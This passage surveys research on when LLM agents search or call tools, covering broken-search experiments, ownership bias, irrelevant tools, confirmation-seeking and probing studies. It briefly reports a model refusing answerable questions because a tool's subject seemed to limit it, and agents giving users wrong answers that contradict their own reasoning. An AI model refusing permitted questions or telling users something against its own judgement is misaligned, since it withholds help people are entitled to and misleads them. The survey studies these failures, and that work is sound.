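No published experiment seems to have changed only the value of a right answer and measured how often a model searched. Such an experiment would not be difficult, since the prompt could stay the same except for the points gained for a right answer and lost for a search. If searching always gives the right answer, a model that maximizes its points should search whenever its confidence is below the level in the table.

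| | Right answer earns 1 point | Right answer earns 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Search costs 0.1 points | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Search costs 0.4 points | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Two of the cells have the same cut-off, 0.90, although every number in one is four times the corresponding number in the other. A goal-directed model should search equally often in both. If it searches more where the numbers are larger, it is probably reacting to their size, as the models that played the prisoner's dilemma may have done. If it searches at the same rate in all four cells, its searches do not depend on the payoffs. The test should include many questions on which the model is between 60% and 97.5% confident, because outside that range a goal-directed model should make the same choice in every cell.

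Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained on examples of when to stop gathering information may learn misleading cues, such as stopping when a conversation is long or the last reply sounds confident. Their method, *CaRT*, instead trains models on pairs of conversations that differ as little as possible. In a medical case, one conversation ends with a question and answer that make a correct diagnosis much more likely, and the other ends with a less useful exchange. The model has to stop in the first and continue in the second, so it cannot rely on the length of the conversation to decide.

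A test of stakes should let the model reason before it decides, since Qwen3-8B could weigh costs only when it reasoned first. The test should also include a version that deducts points for answering from memory instead of for searching, with the same numbers and most of the same words. In that version, a model that searches to earn points should search more as the deduction grows, while one that has merely learned to search less when a deduction is mentioned would search less in both versions.

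## Whether search stops when the information is useless

A goal-directed agent should stop searching once the results can no longer help. To test whether agents do this, researchers need to know that the information is useless and whether the agent has noticed. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that they could break and repair. They separately recorded how seven agents judged its results and what the agents did next.

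### A search tool that breaks

The agents answered HotpotQA questions that require two facts. Each question came with its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup in the current article, or a final answer. When the researchers broke the tool, it returned a paragraph from another question's library.

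The tool followed one of six schedules. It worked throughout, failed throughout, worked for two results and then failed, or failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. An agent that always gave up after the first failure would miss every recovery, and one that never gave up would waste all its actions when the tool failed throughout.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked there whether the latest result was useful or useless. In other copies, they asked how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued, and how likely if it answered now. The questions never appeared in the agent's own conversation, so they could not influence its next action.

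### Telling evidence from the clock

If a tool is broken from the start, a longer run of failed results also means that more time has passed. An agent may therefore answer more often after four or five failures than after one or two even if the evidence isn't what makes it stop. A simulated agent that ignored the results and always answered at its sixth action scored +0.5 on a measure of this increase.

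Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs with different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen four results. In one run it judged all four useless, and in another it judged only the second useful. The table shows what four simple kinds of agent would do next.

| Kind of agent | All four results useless | Second result useful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at its fifth action | Answers | Answers | 0 |
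| Always waits for its last action | Searches | Searches | 0 |
| Answers after four useless results in a row | Answers | Searches | +1 |
| Answers only if it has found something useful | Searches | Answers | −1 |

The two agents that decide based on elapsed time score zero because the same amount of time has passed in both runs. Real agents are less consistent, so the researchers compared how often these agents answered in each kind of history, averaging over decisions made after three to six results.

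An agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer, so a negative score isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model that separated the effect of earlier useful results from that of the current run of useless ones.

### Accurate judgements and no change in behaviour

The agents called the results of a failing source useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most distinguished these from useful results. When a search first returned a paragraph with one of the needed facts, four of the five models with published figures called it useful 77% to 98% of the time. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time.

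Yet five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions on which they had judged five results in a row useless. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 such questions, and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. On the rest, they nearly always searched until they ran out of actions and so gave no answer.

In the statistical model, each further useless result lowered the chance that the three smallest language models would answer by 1 to 2 percentage points. The models' judgements in their own reasoning showed the same pattern, so it does not depend on questioning a copy.

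Models would often have done better to stop searching. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without being forced, it answered only one of them. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7% of the time when they kept searching.

On its own, this is weaker evidence of habit than it appears. The basic prompt did not mention that actions were limited or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the agents, like the Search-R1 models trained on empty results, had no indication that searching again had any downside. Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers were also wrong 60% of the time, so an agent trying to avoid wrong answers might have chosen not to answer. But it could have stopped searching and said that it had found nothing.

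### Other reasons to keep searching

Zhang and colleagues tested several such explanations by changing the prompt. The table gives the score from the comparison at the same step. A positive score means useless results made the agent more likely to stop.

| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
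| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and the number of actions left | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a price for each call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Permission and a written rule to answer after five | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Software that enforces that rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

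An agent might keep searching because it falsely expects the next result to be better, even if it knows the results so far were useless. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chances if it continued. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering now, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated it, so no single mistake explains all three. When their own estimates favoured answering, Llama-3.1-8B still answered at only 32 of 595 decisions and Qwen2.5-7B at only 267 of 2,443. These estimates are self-reports, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents continued because they expected better results.

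Telling the agents that they could answer from memory barely affected Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B began to stop earlier, but did so whether or not the tool was about to recover. It answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have started working after three failures.

The three smallest models answered much more often on a failing source when the prompt stated the limit of eight actions and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. They gave 51% to 79% of those answers with their last action. Doubling the limit moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth, which roughly doubled the number of calls without improving success.

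When calls are free, however, waiting for the deadline is not irrational, because the source might recover before then. The agents ignored the evidence, but this result doesn't show that ignoring it hurt them.

In another version of the test, a right answer earned 1 point and each call deducted 0.05, so useless calls lowered the score. After five useless results, a small model that answered immediately would be right about 16% of the time, making its answer worth about 0.16 points on average. Two more useless calls before the deadline would deduct 0.10 points. When the source was failing, the three smallest models still waited until their last action to give 53% to 86% of their answers. Only Qwen3-32B stopped partly in response to the evidence, and this effect was less certain in comparisons of histories within the same question.

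Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price differently. It answered 98.5% of the questions with a dead source, typically at its seventh action, and its overall success rose from 51.8% to 66.3%. But at any given step, it was about equally likely to answer whether the source had failed from the start or only from the third result. Apparently it learned from the prompt to answer in time but didn't use the evidence to decide when.

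The agents might have judged each result correctly but lost track of how many were useless. To test this, the researchers added a running count of useless results to the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing to search against answering. The three small models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19.2% to 36.0%, but only because it answered early regardless of the results.

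Another test gave the agents a backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive and recommended when the main tool gave nothing useful. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by then on only 17%, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

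The backup test shows a clearer difference between the models than the other prompt changes do. Llama-3.1-8B kept using a tool it had judged useless even though a working one was available, which is close to what we would expect from a habit. The two Qwen3 models acted on their judgements as soon as they had another way to get the information. They may therefore have kept using a single tool by default when they had no better source, although the recommendation in the prompt may also have caused them to switch.

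### Models that did stop

Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped searching partly in response to the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had failed from the start than when it had failed only from the third result. But it still used its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions on which it judged five results in a row useless. The test covered only 100 questions, but the result suggests that the failure is not universal and may be weaker in more capable models.

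When Qwen3-32B could reason at length before each action, it answered 97% of the questions whose source was dead, usually at its third action, compared with 11% without this thinking mode. But when the source recovered after two failures, it answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real result. Its score on the comparison at the same step was +0.01, though this estimate is based on few decisions and the true value could be well above or below zero.

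Thinking therefore changed the model's tendency from continuing to quitting. Quitting early raised its average success over four of the schedules from 46.4% to 54.0%, so one could not have told from the score that it was ignoring the evidence. When the prompt also stated the budget, the model did seem to base some of its decisions to stop on the evidence, but its average success was 5 points lower than without thinking.

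When its source returned nothing useful, Search-R1, which learned to search from an outcome-only reward, answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until its budget ran out on 45%. It also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgements are weak evidence of whether it acted on them.

### Having the software decide

The researchers then had the surrounding software enforce the rule. After an agent judged five results in a row useless, the software removed its search tools and left only the option to answer. This guaranteed that the agents would score positively on the comparison at the same step, so the meaningful test is whether their answers improved.

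With the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on a dead source rose from zero to 38%, and its average over all six schedules rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The four open models gained between 2.6 and 6.4 points on average. Doubling the budget no longer delayed their answers. The rule also worked better than one that received "useless" signals at random steps, so the timing of the judgements mattered.

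The agents' judgements therefore contained enough information for a better decision, but the agents did not use it. The experiment does not show why. They could have been searching out of habit, but they could also have been reluctant to answer without a source or unable to follow a plan over several steps. Simple software that labelled a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgements.

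### What a simulated failure leaves out

An unrelated paragraph is much easier to recognise as useless than the outdated or slightly wrong page that a real search engine might return. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by returning paragraphs that were on the right topic but lacked the needed facts. The four open models called these useless 84% to 97% of the time, and after five such judgements they answered 2% to 23% of questions. They recognised these paragraphs a little less often than unrelated ones and stopped searching a little more often, but there was still a large gap between how often they recognised useless results and how often they stopped.

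Stopping after five useless results also suited this experiment because sources that recovered did so after at most three failures. When the source instead recovered after five, the enforced rule made the agent give up just too soon, and success fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. The agents did not know when a source would never recover, so continuing to search it would not have looked wasteful to them.

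The main results held up on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had fixed their predictions in advance, and on a separate fact-checking task. Natural failures remain untested. Asking a copy of an agent for its judgement is only one way to find out what the agent represents, and probing its hidden state is another.

### Whether owning a search distorts judgement

Another explanation is that agents misjudge results because they chose the search themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this inertia bias in *From Inertia to Objectivity*. They collected 245 sets of Google results that three people all considered clearly irrelevant, so the right response was to search again with a different query. They showed each set to a model once in a conversation containing the model's own request for the search, and once as reference material from outside. The table shows how often the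 models searched again.

| Model | Results of its own search | Results from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-max | 26.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% |

When a model answered correctly in one version and wrongly in the other, the wrong answer came in the version with the model's own search 91.9% of the time. Superficial features of the results, such as length or word overlap with the query, did not predict which cases would change.

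The experiment shows that the model's own request changes what it does next. It does not show that the request distorts the model's judgement, because the researchers scored only the next action and never asked whether the results were relevant. In an appendix, they describe models that keep selecting pages they have already recognised as irrelevant, which is a failure to act on a correct judgement.

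Zhang, Wan and colleagues provide more direct evidence against distortion. They had each agent judge results within a copy of its own search history, and the agents still recognised nearly all of the useless ones. The failures in their study were easier to recognise, though, so ownership might still distort judgement in less obvious cases.

Habit could also explain the inertia results. In training, opening a page often comes after a search request and a list of results. The model's own request could therefore act as a cue to open a page, and the version with outside material lacks this cue. Such a cue would make a model more likely to open a page whether or not the results were useful. As this predicts, all six models also opened a page more often after their own search than with outside material when the results were relevant. GPT-4.1 opened one 97.6% of the time after its own search and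 85.7% of the time with outside material.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to judge the search results in a separate conversation without the agent's history. A redesigned agent that included this step used a third fewer tokens on a set of research tasks. The second was to train an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for the decision it made immediately after its first search. When results were irrelevant, the trained model searched again 66.9% of the time if they came from its own search and 68.6% of the time if they came from outside, so the effect of ownership had almost disappeared.

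### Tools that cannot help

Zeng and colleagues used BFCL, a standard benchmark, to test models on requests for which every available tool was irrelevant. Leading models still called a tool in 19.8% of cases, and open models did so in 37.5%.

The models may make these calls out of habit when they are given a list of tools. But Zeng and colleagues suspect that the models reason poorly and see a connection between the tool and the request that isn't there. In that case, a model may still be pursuing its goal when it calls the tool. The researchers didn't ask the models whether they considered the tools relevant, so the result shows that pointless calls are common but not whether they come from habit or misunderstanding.

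An unneeded tool can also make a model's answers less accurate even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. The models answered 98.2% correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% when they had a tool on a related topic that could not supply the answer, such as one for looking up data about places.

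| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Llama 3.3 70B called the tool on about three quarters of the questions, although the tool could not answer any of them. This looks like a strong habit of using whatever tool is available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but often refused to answer. For example, it could name the anemometer without a tool, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's subject as the limit of what it should answer.

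This kind of refusal suggests one reason an agent with a broken search tool might be reluctant to answer from memory, though it is neither habitual search nor a search for useful information. Paturi and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rising from 23.4% to 64.4%. In the broken-search experiment, however, permission to answer from memory hardly changed how two of the models behaved, so this can't fully explain the results there.

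Paturi and colleagues also tested whether recent tool use leads to more of it. Earlier in the same conversation, they included a question that needed the tool and the model's successful call. All six models then made fewer unneeded calls. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 76% to 53% and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 16% to 2.8%. If calling a tool were a reflex that each success strengthened, we would expect these rates to rise, at least within a conversation. Seeing what the tool was for may have helped the models recognise when they didn't need it.

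### Ignoring a useful discovery

An agent that seeks information for its goal should also use valuable information it comes across by chance. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting complete solutions where agents would find them. The agents had to write software, work in a command line, or manage everyday apps such as email.

| Type of task | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which they opened or used it |
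|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps | Over 90% | Under 7% |

In the everyday tasks, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The open model gpt-oss-120b saw the listing in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%.

In most of the software runs where the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, its reasoning never mentioned the solution. When Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the agents' reasoning, it found no case in which two models avoided the solution out of suspicion, and few in which they stated a preference for solving the task themselves. The agents may have suspected a trap or considered the solution cheating without writing that down, but it seems more likely that they didn't recognize the solution as relevant.

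The agents could use the solution when something drew their attention to it. When gpt-oss-120b first saw the file, a message asking it to reflect raised the share of command-line runs in which it opened the file from 37% to 53%. An explicit instruction to run the file raised that share to 95%. After seeing the solution, the model used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort.

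When Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a text editor as well as a command line, it solved slightly more software tasks but opened the planted solution in 11.3% of runs, down from 17.4% with the command line alone. They suspect that the editor led the agent straight into a learned routine of editing files. Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect. A model trained only on everyday app tasks solved 44.2% of them, compared with 34.5% for one trained on varied command-line tasks, but it used the solution command in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3%.

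These results show more clearly that the agents used evidence poorly than that they searched out of habit. The agents looked for what their plan required, which was not useless, but they overlooked something better. An agent like this can choose a plan because it serves its goal and still follow that plan too rigidly. It would probably also be slow to notice that its searches had stopped helping.

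### Searching for confirmation

Some apparently needless searches may be the model checking an answer it already has in mind. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) argues that search agents work largely this way. Its main tests used BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that usually ask for a person or thing matching a list of clues. With four attempts at each question and no tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once.

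Fan and colleagues found that, for every model, more than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in an earlier search result. This share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

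The source of a query does not show whether it was worth making. When a question consists of clues, guessing an answer and then checking it can be the most efficient method. The check has value if it could show that the guess is wrong, even if the guess came from the model itself. The low use of evidence is harder to justify because it suggests that agents often fail to benefit from their searches, although the measure misses evidence that an agent used later or without mentioning it.

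In another test, Fan and colleagues removed every document that supported the right answer but left the search engine running. Across six models, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four attempts fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with this search engine. They infer that the agents needed search to confirm their guesses and went wrong when search could not confirm them.

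That fits a search for confirmation, but not a habit that has no influence on the answer. If the agents had searched by reflex and then answered from memory, their scores should have stayed near 26.1%. Evidently, the useless results led them either to accept a wrong answer or to keep searching until they failed to give one. The agents abandoned correct guesses because their searches failed, even though the search engine was at fault.

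Fan and colleagues also wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both. According to *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, The Decoder's news report on the study, the agents took many more steps on the new questions than on BrowseComp, where they finished many questions in just a few. So the agents searched less when they already had a good guess, as we would expect if their goal were to reach a confident answer.

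Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that contradictory search results often change agents' answers, which should rarely happen if agents search only for confirmation. They replaced the right answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones and tested 14 models. The agents repeated the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases on questions they had answered correctly without search. Without search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results.

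In some runs, an agent questioned the false result in its reasoning, and even stated the right answer, before giving the user the wrong one. This is another knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right judgement and then acts against it. These agents gave their own judgements too little weight when deciding what to believe, whereas the agents in the broken-search experiment did so when deciding whether to continue. Agents repeated fewer false answers when told to verify what their tools returned, so part of the problem was that they trusted search results by default.

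## Whether models know when they do not need to search

A model that underestimates its own knowledge may be searching sensibly when it looks up something it knows. But if the model registers that it has the answer and searches anyway, with nothing to gain, the expected benefit of the information can't be driving the search. Agents that kept searching after judging the results useless showed a similar mismatch between judgment and action late in the process. The same mismatch could exist earlier, when a model decides whether to search at all.

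### Tool calls that ignore what the model knows

Zeng and colleagues, whose reward experiment showed that a small penalty eliminates many tool calls, think models misjudge what they know. To measure that knowledge, they had each model answer each mathematics problem 1,024 times without the Python interpreter. They then ran each problem eight more times with the interpreter and counted the calls.

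If models called the tool when they needed it, they should have called it less often on problems they were more likely to solve without it. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent decrease. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without the tool. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they almost never solved.

Models could make both mistakes because they misjudge their own ability, underestimating themselves on easy problems and wrongly believing they have solved the hard ones. But Zeng and colleagues inferred this misjudgement from the calls and never asked the models how confident they were. A habit of opening the interpreter whenever a problem looks like mathematics would also produce calls regardless of what the model knows.

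Zeng and colleagues then trained two models on pairs of attempts at the same problem, teaching them to prefer attempts with few tool calls over attempts with many. Calls by ReTool-32B, which had already learned tool use from reward, fell by 82.8%, and its accuracy rose by about 3%. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by only 22.7%. They conclude that the training made the models' estimates of their own knowledge accurate. But the pairs directly taught the models to make fewer calls, so calls would fall whether the training corrected those estimates or weakened a habit. A cleaner test would correct the estimates without showing the models any examples of making fewer calls.

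### A sign of need before the model replies

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They wrote tasks that a model might or might not need a tool for, covering calculations, facts and procedures such as working out what a program prints. An easy factual task was to name the capital of France, while a hard one was to answer a question about an invented entity, which no model could know.

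The researchers recorded whether the model succeeded at each task without a tool. They then trained a linear probe to predict this from the model's hidden state just before it began its reply. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 new ones.

The probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen task that needs the tool above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Across six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.89 to 0.96.

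Sun and colleagues next used the probe to steer the models. When the probe predicted that a model needed no tool, the software began the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, the reply began with a sentence saying that the model needed one. On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

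The signal was weaker on ordinary search questions. Sun and colleagues trained new probes for Qwen3-4B on six sets of these questions, and the probes scored 0.64 to 0.84. Steering still cut the model's searches on 250 HotpotQA questions from 802 to 404, and its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. Oddly, a prompt telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut the searches to 367 and left accuracy at 26.0%. So a prompt can remove half of a model's searches without lowering accuracy or measuring what the model knows.

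### Information that a model holds but may not use

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. The probe's score doesn't establish this, because the probe may only be detecting how hard the question looks. A hidden state contains a great deal of information about the prompt, and someone who read only the prompt could guess that a language model can add 20 and 20 but will fail at arithmetic with trillions.

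Sun and colleagues partly tested whether their probes were detecting only task difficulty. The probes worked within each level of difficulty, scoring 0.83 to 0.91 on the medium tasks. They also trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. When the model made a little under half a call per task with each probe, accuracy was 84.8% with the original probe and 82.2% with the second. The difficulty probe therefore did nearly as well, and Sun and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out that the original probes rely on surface cues.

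*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing each probe with a classifier given only features of the prompt, such as its length, topic and any year it mentions. Most probing studies omit this comparison. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used a different control, predicting one model's weaknesses from the hidden states of other models. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the correlation was 0.44 using its own states and 0.35 and 0.33 using those of two other models. Other models' states can't contain GLM-4.6V-Flash's self-knowledge, so most of the signal must have come from the task. However, the probes had little data and could have missed a small part of the signal that was specific to the model's own states.

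There is some evidence that a model's hidden states carry information about whether its answer is right, beyond how difficult the question is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once difficulty was taken into account. However, they could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do.

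Even real self-knowledge in a hidden state might not affect what the model does. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing that information from the hidden state hardly affected accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points. These models had only two layers, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model, where the features that best matched a truth probe were often not the ones that drove behaviour.

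In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for what makes a model call a tool. They gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, pairs of prompts that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They then computed the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds of prompt. Adding this difference to the hidden state made the model call a tool in every test pair, including pairs about web search, and subtracting it stopped every call.

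They then removed parts of the prompt to see what made the model inclined to call a tool. The main cause was the template for formatting a call. The model was almost certain to begin a call when the prompt included the template, even with no tool descriptions, and almost never did without it. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features associated with not needing a tool, which suppressed the call.

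This is close to a habit, because the template triggers a call even when the prompt describes no tools. But the model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions, so the behavior wasn't purely reflexive. The model also evidently uses some signal that a tool is unnecessary, though that signal varied with the wording of the request. Gong and colleagues did not vary whether the model knew the answer, so we don't know whether knowing it suppresses calls in the same way.

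### Where judgement and action part

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to find where the decision to use a tool goes wrong. They gave four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten unaided attempts. By this strict standard, a model that got nine of its ten attempts right still counted as needing the tool.

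The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Many of these errors were failures to call a needed tool. The table shows the share of factual questions on which each model searched, calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | When it needed to search | When it did not |
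|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% |

Every model searched more often when it needed to, so need had some influence on whether it searched. But each model still failed to search on more than half of the questions where it needed help. Either a strong habit of searching or a sound estimate of its own knowledge would have led it to search on more of them.

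Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it was about to call it. When a model made the wrong decision, the first probe was usually right about whether the tool was needed. They therefore attribute most of the errors to the step from judgement to action, and name this a knowing-doing gap. The errors were common even when the first probe's confidence was very high.

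That conclusion depends on treating the probe's output as the model's judgement. Cheng and colleagues trained the probe to predict the true need, so naturally it was often right where the model's action was wrong. An accurate classifier given only the question would produce the same result, which would not show that the model knew the true need. They tested the second probe by pushing the hidden state along its direction, which corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong decisions. No such test exists for the first probe, and they acknowledge that its evidence is only correlational.

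When asked before each question whether a tool was necessary, the models answered poorly. On the factual questions, the correlation between their answers and true need ranged from −0.04 to 0.19 in three models. It could not be calculated for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, which always answered no. Three of the four models then mostly followed their own answers, contradicting them on at most 13% of the questions. Simply being asked changed the decision whether to search on 21% to 35% of the questions.

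The same models therefore appear to misjudge their needs if we treat their replies as their judgement, but to judge soundly and then ignore that judgement if we use the probe instead. Either way, asking one question beforehand can prevent or cause a search, so searching is not a fixed reflex. However, a model may simply be staying consistent with what it has just written.

### Judging the need and judging the benefit

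A model may detect that it lacks an answer without being able to predict whether a search will find it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these two judgements. In one task, models wrote descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chats. Each model did this without search, with compulsory search, and with a free choice of whether to search. The table gives factuality scores from 0 to 1 for five of the seven models, with the share of requests on which they searched in brackets. The last column takes the better of the no-search and compulsory-search results for each request.

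| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5, the strongest of them, searched on about a third of the requests and gained nothing overall. The best choices in hindsight would have involved slightly more searching, so its problem was which requests it searched on, not how many. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 overstates this mistake, because no model can compare both results before choosing. GPT-5.5's answers also vary between attempts, so taking the better of two would raise its average even if searching had no effect.

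Llama 3.2 3B searched every time and Mistral never did, so neither adapted its choice to the request. Searching raised Llama's average score from 0.58 to 0.70, so although its policy looks like a habit, searching every time was the right choice based on that average alone.

Wu and colleagues asked the models, in a separate prompt that mentioned no tools, whether they needed help. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had answered that it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after answering that it didn't. This is better evidence of a knowing-doing gap than a probe can give, because the judgement comes from the model's own answer. It still isn't decisive, because a model can be confident that it knows who someone is and expect a search to turn up a few more details.

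Wu and colleagues treat each call as a sign that the model expected the tool to help, but a model that searches out of habit would call the tool without expecting anything. To find out what a model expects, researchers would have to ask it, before it decides whether to search, how much searching would improve its answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden states of the six open models. Classifiers that predicted whether a model needed to search were generally more accurate than the models' own reports. Others predicted whether a search would help, but they improved the models' decisions only slightly and inconsistently, probably because the benefit of a search depends not only on the model and the question, as need does, but also on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it. When GPT-OSS-120B already scored high without searching, forcing it to search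 made 32% of its answers worse.

A model may estimate accurately how likely it is to be right from memory but misjudge how much a search would help. Even a goal-directed model that knew exactly what it knew could then search too much, because it expected too much of the results. This complicates the proposal to test for habit by correcting a model's view of its own knowledge. If the model kept searching after the correction, researchers would have to check whether it overrated the search engine before they could attribute the searches to habit.

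### What a stated reason proves

Models that reason in writing often explain why they are about to search. A model might write that it isn't sure of a date and should look it up, which is what a goal-directed searcher would think. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) calls a search faithful if it follows from a knowledge gap identified in the preceding reasoning. This measures whether the search is consistent with the written reasoning. But a model that learned by imitation could have learned the explanation and the search as parts of one routine, with neither causing the other.

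In one condition of the experiment by Sun and colleagues, models had to reason about whether they needed a tool before they acted, and this changed their behaviour. Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost only 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen3-4B made about half as many calls, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.4%, so it had also skipped some calls that it needed. The two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then almost never produced a valid call, which is more a failure to carry out a decision than a change of mind. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

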